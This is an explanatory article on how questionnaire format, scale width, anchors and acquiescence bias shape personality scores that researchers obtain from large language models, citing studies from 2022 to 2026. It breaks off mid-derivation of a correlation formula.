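# Likert, forced-choice and open-ended formats for measuring language model personality

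## Personality tests and three ways of asking a language model

A personality test, or inventory, is a list of short statements about how someone behaves, with a rule that turns the answers into scores on a handful of traits. Psychologists built these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Researchers have the model rate each statement by itself, choose between statements, or write freely so that someone can score the text. The same model can get different trait scores from each format, so it is unclear how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the format.

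Researchers could easily give human personality inventories to language models because the inventories are already text. In 2022, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a personality inventory and a survey of human values. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models and checked whether the scores met the standards that psychologists set for tests of people.

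### The Big Five and the scoring of items

Most of this work measures the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe people. Openness covers imagination and an interest in ideas and art; conscientiousness covers order, self-discipline and getting things done; extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy; agreeableness covers trust, compassion and respect for others; and neuroticism covers a tendency toward anxiety, low mood and irritation. Each trait has narrower facets, and inventories divide the traits differently. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, list six facets per trait, while the second edition of the Big Five Inventory, the BFI-2, has three. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, kept only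 the six of the BFI-2's 15 facets that they expected to surface in ordinary chat, so assertiveness alone represents extraversion. Two scores for the same trait may therefore be based on rather different content.

An item is one statement or question in a test. "Make plans and stick to them" is a forward-keyed item for conscientiousness because agreeing with it raises the score. "Don't see things through" is reverse-keyed for the same trait because agreeing with it lowers the score. Keying doesn't depend on whether an item is flattering. "Remain calm under pressure" describes something nearly everyone admires, but it is a reverse-keyed item for neuroticism.

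To get a trait score, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers so that a higher number always means more of the trait, then averages the answers for that trait. On a scale from 1 to 7, flipping means subtracting the answer from 8; Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a scale from 1 to 5 and subtracted from 6. Suppose a model gives 6 to "Make plans and stick to them" and 2 to "Don't see things through". The second answer becomes 6, and the conscientiousness score is 6. If another model gives 6 to both, its second answer becomes 2 and its score is 4, the middle of the scale. Researchers mix the two kinds of item because this exposes, and partly cancels, response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end whatever the item is about.

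Averaging treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a hidden trait level from the pattern of answers, drops that assumption. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) scores its questionnaires this way, with a separate parameter for how sharply each item distinguishes high from low levels of its trait. The two methods can give different results for the same answers, so the choice of scoring method is a source of variation between studies.

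### Scores that repeat and scores that mean something

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity. In a reliable test, the same respondent gets about the same score on a second sitting, and scores on the items for one trait rise and fall together. The usual measure of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as agreement increases. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which even a highly reliable test may not do.

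Validity is harder to establish, and Serapio-García and colleagues broke it into three parts they could check. They gave each model two Big Five inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44. Extraversion on the long test should correlate with extraversion on the short one (convergent validity) and much less with other traits on the short one, such as agreeableness (discriminant validity). They required the average difference between these two kinds of correlation to be at least 0.40 (correlations range from −1 to 1). Each trait should also relate to outside measures as it does in people (criterion validity). Larger models and models trained to follow instructions did better on these checks. But the 11 outside measures were also psychological tests, which the same models filled in through the same kind of prompt. A habit of answering all the tests in a similar way could therefore raise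 the correlations even if the models lacked the traits.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. An empathy scale, a mindfulness scale and a six-trait personality inventory, which measure different things in people, all had absolute correlations above .92 with this dimension. Plisiecki and colleagues traced it partly to how readily a model endorses statements about having inner experiences, and partly to how socially desirable the statements are. This explanation is incomplete, because the item properties they had people rate accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension. Still, the finding shows that a model's score on an empathy questionnaire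 does not necessarily measure empathy.

Reliability, by contrast, is easy to obtain with models. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, ran nine models through seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English, and the answers were so consistent that the profiles could be used to identify the model. Contreras wrote new items about things models actually do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and got alphas of .930 and above, but the scores correlated at only .09 on average with human raters' judgements of the same models' behaviour. A stable score is evidence that a model answers the questionnaire consistently, and a separate argument is needed to show that it is evidence of anything else.

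### One pair of statements in three formats

In their inventory, Okada and colleagues pair "Make plans and stick to them", for conscientiousness, with "Cheer people up", for extraversion, because the two statements sound about equally good. Their social desirability ratings are 8.75 and 8.68 on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows how a researcher might use the statements in each format. The wording of the first two rows follows Okada and colleagues' prompts, but the open questions and all the answers are invented for illustration.

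| Format | What the researcher asks | A possible answer | What the scorer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | How accurately does "Make plans and stick to them" describe you, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate)? The same, separately, for "Cheer people up" | 6, and 6 | A level for each trait |
| Graded forced choice | Which of the two describes you more accurately, from 1 (the left one, much more) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right one, much more)? | 3 | A slight lean toward planning, and no level for either trait |
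| Open-ended | "Tell me about a week when you had too much to do." "A friend arrives in low spirits. What happens next?" | Two paragraphs of text | Text that someone still has to score |

In the Likert format, the respondent rates each statement separately on an ordered scale. The scale width is the number of points, here seven, and a point's anchor is the number or words attached to it. The format is simple and gives a level for every trait. Its weakness is that different kinds of respondent can give the same ratings. In the invented answers, the pair of sixes may come from a respondent who plans carefully and also cheers people up, or from one who gives 6 to anything pleasant.

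A forced-choice item makes the respondent rank statements or pick one. In the graded version, which Okada and colleagues used, the respondent also indicates how strong the preference is. But a respondent who is very high on both traits being compared and one who is very low on both can each give the neutral answer, 4. Adding up such choices yields ipsative scores, which show a trait's strength only relative to the same respondent's other traits. Comparing trait levels between respondents requires further modelling.

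Open-ended questions give the model no scale on which to favour one end, but the answers must still be turned into numbers. An LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's text, now often does this. Zhang and colleagues used 18 open questions that asked for concrete behaviour instead of self-description, each with its own five-level rubric. For one assertiveness question, level 1 describes a respondent who almost never states a view and follows others throughout, and level 5 describes one who pushes others toward a preferred direction and holds firm when they disagree. The judge had to quote passages from the answer as evidence and ignore length and vivid writing. It scored each answer three times, and Zhang and colleagues took the mean.

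Some free-text tests are closer to a questionnaire. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, a 2026 paper on adjusting a model's personality, gives the model the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and has it write a sentence of under 15 words about itself for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then converts each sentence to a number from 1 to 5. This is still self-report, but the judge assigns the rating instead of the model being tested. Lee and colleagues instead kept fixed options and dropped the self-description. They expanded "I'm outgoing and sociable" into a scenario about someone whose solitary walks have turned into social occasions. The model chooses which of four courses of action to recommend, two typical of a more extraverted respondent and two of a less extraverted one. When two studies disagree about "open" and "closed" formats, it helps to check whether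 one has the model describe itself while the other has it do something.

### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model can't tick a box as a person does, so researchers have several ways of deciding what it answered. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same item can therefore get a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how closely the software's picks follow the probabilities.

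The most direct method is to let the model write and then search the text for the answer. Okada and colleagues told their models to return only one integer, and resubmitted the prompt when they got anything else. Contreras asked for a small structured record containing one number, presented every item 30 times in fresh conversations, and averaged the results. In a stricter method, the software blocks every token that does not belong to a valid option. A third method generates no text and reads the probabilities of the answer tokens. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the options this way. A 2026 study of moral choices, *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labelled two alternatives "1" and "2" and compared the probabilities of those two tokens. Researchers can only estimate such choice probabilities for people by asking them many times.

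Probabilities can also give an average directly. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five answers, rescaled to add up to 1, the expected score is

s = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅.

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.1 to the answer 3, 0.7 to 4 and 0.2 to 5 has an expected score of 4.1, and the average of many sampled answers would approach the same value. Contreras compared the two measures for the seven models in the study whose answer probabilities were available. The means of 30 sampled answers correlated with the probability-weighted scores at about r = .999. For these models and this prompt, it makes no practical difference which measure a researcher uses.

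The result does not extend to every prompt. Contreras's instructions fixed where the answer would appear, and much of the trouble with reading probabilities comes from reading them at the wrong position in the response. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may begin with a phrase such as "I believe", so the first token is not an option. Or it may begin a sentence like "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is an article but looks like a choice of option A. According to evidence summarised in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the one the model writes, and the mismatch is larger in models that are worse at following instructions.

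In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) measured how much the method of reading answers matters, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They checked whether the answers stayed the same when they reversed the order of the options and replaced full wording with letters. For the largest models, agreement was .74 when they constrained the output and .27 when they read first-token probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The models were answering attitude questions on behalf of described voters, so the exact figures may not hold for personality items. Still, a gap this large is a reason to distrust any comparison of two formats in which the researcher also changed the method of reading answers.

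The method also determines what happens to refusals. In Shao and colleagues' study, 13.32% of items had no valid answer even after retries. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.81%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 1.94%. About a quarter of the extraversion items on the Big Five questionnaire went unanswered, while questions about dominance or cruelty almost always got an answer. Contreras, who retried until an answer came, recorded refusals for under 0.1% of items in every model. Retrying until an answer came must explain some of the difference between the studies, but it cannot explain all of it, because they used different items, prompts and mostly different models. Constrained output and token probabilities return a number even where the model would have declined if allowed to write freely, and nobody can tell that number from a real answer in the data.

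### Default answers and assigned personas

Researchers use the phrase "a model's personality" for two things. One is how the model answers by default, when nobody has told it who to be. Shao and colleagues and Contreras measured this, as did Plisiecki and colleagues in their main condition. The other is how the model answers in an assigned role. Okada and colleagues drew 50 artificial personality profiles at random, described each one in phrases like "You are very ...", and told the model to answer as that person would. An instruction to be honest then means giving answers that are true of the persona.

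With default answers there is no known correct result, and each model counts as one respondent, so a study of 25 models has a sample of 25. With assigned personas the researcher knows what the profile should be and can compute persona recovery, the correlation between the trait levels written into the persona and the levels the test returns. Okada and colleagues chose personas for this reason. A format that pushed every answer toward the middle would appear to resist flattering self-description, and researchers could see that it had also erased the differences it was supposed to measure only if they had a known profile to compare against.

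However, good recovery may show little more than the model's ability to read its instructions. Zhang and colleagues built personas of 75 well-known characters and public figures and compared the models' self-ratings with trait scores based on votes by users of a public website. The correlation was .95 when the prompt stated the traits and about .30 when the model had to infer the personality from dialogue. Some studies fall between the two designs. Serapio-García and colleagues prefixed each item with a short biography, which might mention a liking for remodelling homes. These biographies give no trait levels but make the answers vary enough to analyse.

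Results do not automatically transfer between assigned personas and models' default answers. Contreras tested the default answers of 25 models with direct ratings and with scenario choices meant to capture the same tendencies, and the two orderings of the models were unrelated, with a mean correlation of −.067. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings with scenario choices across their 75 personas and found a mean correlation of .80. The studies used different traits and items, so the comparison is not a controlled one. Part of the explanation is probably that the personas differed widely, whereas current models have similar default profiles. Shao and colleagues found most of these profiles helpful, conscientious, emotionally stable and little inclined to dominate. A change of format can easily reorder models that differ so little. A format that recovers assigned personas well may therefore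 still fail to rank models meaningfully when they have no assigned persona.

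## Scale width, numbers and words on a rating scale

A researcher who uses a Likert scale must decide how many points it will have, whether to include a neutral midpoint, and what numbers or words will label each point. Okada and colleagues used seven points, while Contreras used five and labelled every one. Several experiments suggest that these choices affect models' responses, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable. Most of these experiments, however, had models answer opinion surveys or score texts, and only a few used a personality inventory.

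### Converting one scale into another

To compare ratings from scales of different widths, researchers convert them to numbers between 0 and 1:

converted rating = (rating − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest points on the scale. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = .75. The formula also handles scales that don't start at 1. On a scale from −2 to 2 the same position carries the number 1, and (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) is again .75.

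If scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a model that always picks the point just below the top scores higher on a wider scale. It scores .75 by picking 4 on a five-point scale, .83 by picking 6 on a seven-point scale, and .90 by picking 9 on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 10.

| Points on the scale | Distance between neighbouring points | Score for the point below the top | Score for the midpoint |
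|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .33 | .67 | no midpoint |
| 5 | .25 | .75 | .50 |
| 6 | .20 | .80 | no midpoint |
| 7 | .17 | .83 | .50 |
| 11 | .10 | .90 | .50 |

Widening the scale from five points to eleven raises the imaginary model's score by .15, although its habit is the same. That is a large shift for this kind of data. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to four models. Average conscientiousness scores ran from 4.08 for Gemini 1.0 Pro to 4.50 for GPT-4-Turbo on a five-point scale, a range of about .10 after conversion. A wider scale could therefore change the imaginary model's score by more than the difference between the highest and lowest of these four models.

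The conversion works well for a model that answers by position, choosing the point three quarters of the way along the scale. Such a model would choose 4 out of 5, alternate between 5 and 6 out of 7, and alternate between 7 and 8 on the scale from 0 to 10, averaging about .75 after conversion each time. A third model might ignore position and go by the words, so its score would depend on where the researcher had put "moderately accurate". Telling these three models apart requires giving them the same items on scales of at least two widths.

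### Adding points

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, October 2026) is the most systematic test of scale design. Five current models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model scored each text on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and were signed (such as −2 to 2) or unsigned (such as 1 to 5). The paper compared scales that differed in only one of these respects, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

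They measured the effect by the average distance that a text's score moved after conversion to the 0-to-1 range, and by the share of texts that changed category when that range was cut into equal thirds (low, middle and high).

| What changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | .098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | .098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | .085 | 20.3% |

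Scores moved by about a tenth of the scale's range, which would be 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and about one text in five changed category.

In one of these comparisons, between decimals and whole numbers, finer scales reduced the shift in scores, from .146 on 3-point scales to .078 on 21-point scales. Rounding explains much of the difference. A model that would place a text at .70 using decimals has to choose between .50 and 1.00 on a 3-point scale, which shifts the score by at least .20. On a 21-point scale, .70 is one of the options, and rounding to the nearest point never shifts a score by more than .025. The .078 shift is about three times that maximum, so the models must also have placed texts differently when they had to answer in whole numbers, or their scores varied from run to run, or probably both.

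The share of texts that changed category, by contrast, stayed between 18.2% and 20.1% at every width. Whether a text changes category depends on how close its score was to a cut-off as well as on how far the score moved. On a scale from 0 to 20, a move from 6 (.30) to 7.2 (.36) is small but takes a text from the low third to the middle third. A move from .70 to .95 is about four times as large but leaves the text in the top third. Jo and colleagues also found that scores bunched at particular values, such as the midpoint and whole numbers, so a small shift in a bunch near a cut-off can move many texts into another category at once. A personality study that sorts models into "high" and "low" on a trait runs the same risk, and a finer scale would not necessarily reduce it.

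Changing the number of points mattered more when the models had to give whole numbers, as personality inventories usually require. The average shift was .128 with whole numbers and .068 with decimals. Giving the models a written rubric with detailed scoring instructions didn't help, since sensitivity was within .007 of what it was with a short prompt. More reasoning before the answer helped only slightly.

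The effect of changing the scale depended heavily on the property being scored. Changes of scale moved 8% to 10% of film reviews into another category, compared with 29% to 40% of comments rated for toxicity, so no general correction can convert scores from one scale to another. Adding points to the scale also did not reliably bring scores closer to human labels. For sentiment, agreement with those labels was lowest on the 3-point whole-number scales. For political leaning, it fell as whole-number scales got longer, although those labels described the news outlet rather than the sentence.

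These findings all concern models scoring texts written by other people, such as film reviews. A model rating itself on "I am the life of the party" has no such text to base its score on, and it could be more or less sensitive to the scale. The study bears more directly on LLM judges, which score texts on numbered scales.

In a smaller experiment, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared 4-, 5- and 6-point scales. GPT-4o and four other models rated job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The width of the scale made a statistically detectable difference for five of the six cultural dimensions, but the effects were small, between .03 and .09. On the same measure, telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant had effects of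 up to .37.

Even these small effects may not come from width alone, because the labels changed too. On the 4- and 5-point scales, "Very likely" was the top point and converts to 1.00. On the 6-point scale, the top point was "Extremely likely", and "Very likely" converts to .80. A model that answered "Very likely" on every scale would therefore score lower on the 6-point scale, even if the answer meant the same thing each time. Any experiment on width has this problem unless the researcher labels only the ends of the scale, because extra points need extra labels.

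Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of scales, with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points. They had three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters rate their agreement with statements from American opinion surveys, then measured how far the pattern of ratings was from people's answers. Two-point scales matched people's answers markedly less well than the others, and the results changed little from four points up. This measure could miss some effects of scale width, because a model's ratings could shift with width while staying equally far from the human answers. Still, the results suggest that going from two points to four matters more than going from five to nine.

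Two-option answers also differed from the others in a test by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), reported in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. They gave three OpenAI models one proposition, that business model A is better than business model B, and asked each model for a yes or no, a rating on five points and a number from 0 to 100, 20 times per format. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" to the yes-or-no question, but its ratings and 0-to-100 answers leaned toward "Yes". o4-mini was fairly consistent across the three formats. The test shows that changing the answer format can change the direction of an answer as well as its strength, and no conversion formula can correct for that. One proposition and 20 samples per format are too few to show how common such reversals are.

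The evidence on scale width is mixed for people. In the research that Jo and colleagues review, extra points sometimes made a test more internally consistent, but very fine scales sometimes made it less so. There is little direct evidence on how width affects language models' answers to personality inventories. The studies that changed other features of a Big Five scale kept it at five points, so converting Okada and colleagues' seven-point ratings to compare them with a five-point study relies on the ruler assumption.

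### Taking away the midpoint

A scale with an even number of points has no neutral answer, so a model with no consistent tendency on an item must still choose a side. Contreras kept a labelled neutral midpoint to give models an answer for such items. On a four-point scale converted to a 0-to-1 range, the two middle options become .33 and .67, so choosing either one puts the item's score .17 away from neutral.

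Whether this affects the trait score depends on which way the model leans and how the items are keyed. If the model leans each way equally often, the errors cancel. If it always leans toward agreement, a forward-keyed item scores .67 and a reverse-keyed item scores .33 after flipping. A trait with equal numbers of both then comes out at .50, while a trait with only forward-keyed items comes out at .67. An even scale is therefore riskier for an inventory with unbalanced keying.

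A midpoint helps only if models use it, and Merzlyakova and colleagues found that their three models often didn't. Part of their test used short stories that deliberately left out the information needed to answer a question, such as which of two pupils was bad at maths. The models chose "cannot be determined" 50% to 79% of the time when it was one of three options, but gave a neutral rating only 22% to 43% of the time when asked how much they agreed with a statement such as "The boy is bad at math". (On scales with four or more points and no midpoint, the central points counted as neutral.) Merzlyakova and colleagues note that the low figures may partly reflect models using strong disagreement to reject a statement that the story doesn't support.

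The averages did not show any of this. Gemma 3, one of the three models, had an average bias of −0.1% on these stories. Yet it strongly agreed with the stereotype in 24.4% of its ratings, and about as many equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled these out. Similarly, a trait average of 3 on a five-point personality scale may come from a model that answers 3 throughout or from one that answers 1 to half the items and 5 to the rest. Readers cannot tell which from the average alone, but the spread of the answers would show it.

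Models sometimes supplied a midpoint when the scale had none. On two-point scales, Mistral 7B occasionally answered with a number that wasn't on the scale, as in "3 (There is no difference)". Merzlyakova and colleagues excluded these answers. If the model had been restricted to tokens for valid options, each one would have been a 1 or a 2. Khan and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they removed a "no preference" option from choices between two outcomes.

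### Numbers, words and signs as anchors

The same five points can be labelled with numbers, words or both, and the model can answer with either. Khan and colleagues tested this on 180 four-point questions from international opinion surveys that people in 15 countries had answered. In one comparison, the model saw the same numbered list of options but had to return either the number ("2") or the full text ("Rather important"). In the other, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important".

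The effect of changing the format was compared with the variation between countries, whose average answers had a standard deviation of .114 on the 0-to-1 range. Changes in format frequently moved a model's answers by more than that, though not for every model and every change. A researcher who wanted to know which country a model's opinions resembled could get a different answer by asking the model for words instead of a number.

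Reversing a numbered scale changes both an answer's position and its number. "Very important", for example, moves from the top of the list to the bottom, and its number changes from 1 to 4. A model that favours the first option and a model that favours the digit 1 would both change their answers, so the experiment can't tell the two biases apart. The Big Five prompts in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) remove the number by having the model answer in words. They require one exact phrase, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and list the phrases from high to low in one version and from low to high in another. One of the prompts still includes the standard instruction to "write a number next to each statement", but then requires only a phrase. Such remnants of paper questionnaires are another difference between studies that readers are unlikely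 to notice.

The numbers on a scale can also affect how people interpret its ends. A scale from 0 to 10 suggests that the low end means the absence of a quality, while a scale from −5 to 5 suggests that it means the quality's opposite. In a 1991 experiment reviewed by Jo and colleagues, Schwarz and others used both sets of numbers with the same verbal endpoints. Respondents chose the lower half of the scale less often when its numbers were negative.

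Jo and colleagues found that using a signed scale, one that includes negative numbers, strongly affected ratings of toxicity, the only one of their three properties that runs from absence to presence. When decimals were allowed, the models placed 47% to 52% of comments in the top third of signed scales, compared with 12% to 22% on unsigned scales. The models seem to have taken 0 to mean "not toxic" even when the prompt gave that meaning to the negative number at the bottom of the scale, so any trace of toxicity pushed the score into the upper half. For sentiment and political leaning, which have two opposite poles, including negative numbers had about as much effect as changing the scale's width.

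Some personality items use a scale with two opposite ends, such as "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", and signed numbers fit these well enough. Others use a scale that runs from none to a lot, such as "not at all like me" to "very much like me". The toxicity evidence suggests that signed numbers could inflate scores on this second kind of scale. This prediction comes from text scoring, but it would be easy to test on a personality inventory.

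### Labels and option order on the Big Five

Two studies that first appeared in 2023 examined labels and option order on personality inventories and reached opposite conclusions. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave 300 Big Five items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using each of three prompts from earlier studies. The first prompt listed five options lettered A to E, the second listed five numbered options, and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree". They also ran each prompt with the scale reversed. For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts showed a statistically significant difference. For the Llama 2 models, 19 to 26 of 30 did.

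ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with letters, 3.32 with numbered options and 2.57 with the bare scale. Labels weren't the only cause, since the prompts also differed in their wording and in whether the item came before or after the options. But all five trait scores fell across the three prompts, including neuroticism, which went from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52. A change in how readily ChatGPT picked the high end of the scale would explain this better than a change in its measured personality, which would hardly make it less conscientious, less open and less neurotic by similar amounts.

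When Gupta and colleagues reversed the bare scale, so that 5 stood for agreement instead of 1, ChatGPT's openness score rose from 2.57 to 3.60, and the other four traits moved in the same way. For each trait, the original and reversed scores add up to between 5.90 and 6.17. Since flipping a five-point answer subtracts it from 6, ChatGPT seems to have given much the same numbers both times, whatever they stood for. Gupta and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion. The pattern doesn't appear in the Llama 2 models, or where every point had its own words and reversing the lettered list moved openness only from 4.48 to 4.03. Gupta and colleagues cite studies of people in which reversing the options left personality results unchanged.

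Huang and colleagues used a much larger design and reached a more favourable verdict on the 44-item inventory, concluding that GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores were satisfactorily reliable. They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label (Arabic numerals, and letters and Roman numerals, each in upper and lower case) and two option orders, for 2,500 configurations. They then compared the model's average score under each setting with its average under all the others. Only 7 of 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points on the five-point scale. Arabic numerals lowered extraversion by 0.14, and the two option orders differed by 0.16 on conscientiousness.

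The study's own data leave room for doubt about this conclusion. Of the 2,500 configurations, 77 gave scores far from the rest, and nearly all of these were in Arabic or Chinese, used Arabic numerals and had 1 stand for strong agreement. Here, too, the model had to match numbers to labels in the reverse of the usual order. The conclusion also depends on the model. Across the 2,500 configurations, GPT-3.5-Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of about 0.4, well below the 0.7 to 0.9 found between people. GPT-4-Turbo's were 0.72 to 0.87, so its scores varied about as much across prompts as human scores vary between people, although language and item wording contributed to that variation along with labels and order.

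The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Huang and colleagues averaged the scores for each label over hundreds of combinations of the other settings, which cancels shifts in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues compared individual prompts. Most studies of model personality use one or a few prompts, so the comparison between individual prompts better reflects the risk they face.

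Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured that risk more precisely in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave the Big Five Inventory to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and each model answered as five different personas. They used five versions of each persona description, five of the instruction and five of each item, along with five sets of option symbols: 1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and the arbitrary x1–x5. This gave 625 prompts, all meant to be equivalent, for every item and persona. They reworded the personas themselves, adapted the instructions from earlier research and took the item paraphrases from a set that other researchers had validated. They read the probabilities of the five answers under each prompt and measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each movement is the amount of probability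 moved multiplied by the number of points it travels. If a model is certain of 4 under one prompt and certain of 5 under another, the distance is 1.

Answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model, or about an eighth to a quarter of the five-point scale's range. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The symbols had the most effect on Llama models and the instructions on Qwen models. Schwager and colleagues then compared how much of the explained variation came from the persona, the only part of the prompt that should matter, and how much from the other four parts. The persona's share grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters the irrelevant parts accounted for more than half on some items.

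Some of this may come from the personas. They were general descriptions of people, and if they contained little about the Big Five, the effect of the persona would look weak. The models were also small, and Schwager and colleagues took their answers from token probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes. The result doesn't show that today's largest models are as sensitive to a change from numbers to letters. It does show that the choice of symbols isn't neutral, since the symbols carry no meaning and still affected answers more than paraphrasing the item did in most of the models tested.

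Merzlyakova and colleagues found less sensitivity to scale direction. They ran every scale with high numbers meaning agreement and again with high numbers meaning disagreement. The two versions were generally equally close to the human answers, except for Llama 3.1 8B on two-point scales, where the gap was large. Reversing the numbers may have done less harm than in Khan and colleagues' survey questions because the prompts had the model rate a full statement on an explicitly labelled scale. The two studies also used different outcome measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

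Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging a persona's answers over all the equivalent prompts and comparing the averages with those of people who filled in the same inventory, but they haven't tried it. Averaging over labels and orders could remove shifts that vary from prompt to prompt. It would not remove habits that a model shows under every prompt, such as agreeing with most statements. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) addresses the problem of separating such habits from traits.

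## Separating a trait from a habit of answering high or low

Mixing forward- and reverse-keyed items lets researchers detect response bias, estimate its size and separate it from the trait. The best-known form of this bias in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it is about. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff used a small statistical model to estimate the bias and separate it from the trait in 56 language models and about 21,000 people.

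### Two estimates from one set of answers

Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum:

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is the same for every item, and raises all the answers if it is positive or lowers them if it is negative. The noise differs from item to item and mostly averages out over a long test.

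A respondent's mean answer to the forward-keyed items, F, is therefore about θ + b. The mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before anyone flips them, R, is about 2m − θ + b. Subtracting R from F removes b, and adding the two removes θ:

trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the difference is 0.3, so the trait estimate is 3.3, just above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.9, so the bias estimate is +0.9. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.2 and call the model extraverted, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.6 to 2.4 and call it rather introverted.

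Most inventories fall between these extremes. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary score (flip, then average) equals θ + (1 − 2p)b. For the model in the example, a test with one reverse-keyed item in four gives 3.75. A test with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items gives 3.3, the same as the trait estimate, so balancing an inventory corrects for the answering habit without any modelling.

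| Invented respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean, before flipping | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Extraverted, with no bias | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Answers 5 to everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Answers 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Respondents who give the same number for every item get a trait estimate of 3, which looks like an average personality but contains no information about personality. Adding the bias to the trait level also ignores the ends of the scale. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of +0.9 should average 5.4 on the forward-keyed items, which is impossible on a five-point scale. Meyer and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple, and note that it leaves out other habits, such as favoring extreme answers or the midpoint.

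### How much of the difference between models is bias

For their main test, Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models, including three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed. Each model saw each item in a fresh conversation. The comparison group was 20,993 people who had filled in the same inventory.

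They then correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in extraversion, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and the correlation is positive. The correlations ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism in people, and from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion in models.

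A correlation of this kind converts directly into a share. Call the variance of trait levels between respondents T and the variance of their biases B. F and R each have variance T + B. Their covariance is B − T, because the bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs. The correlation is therefore

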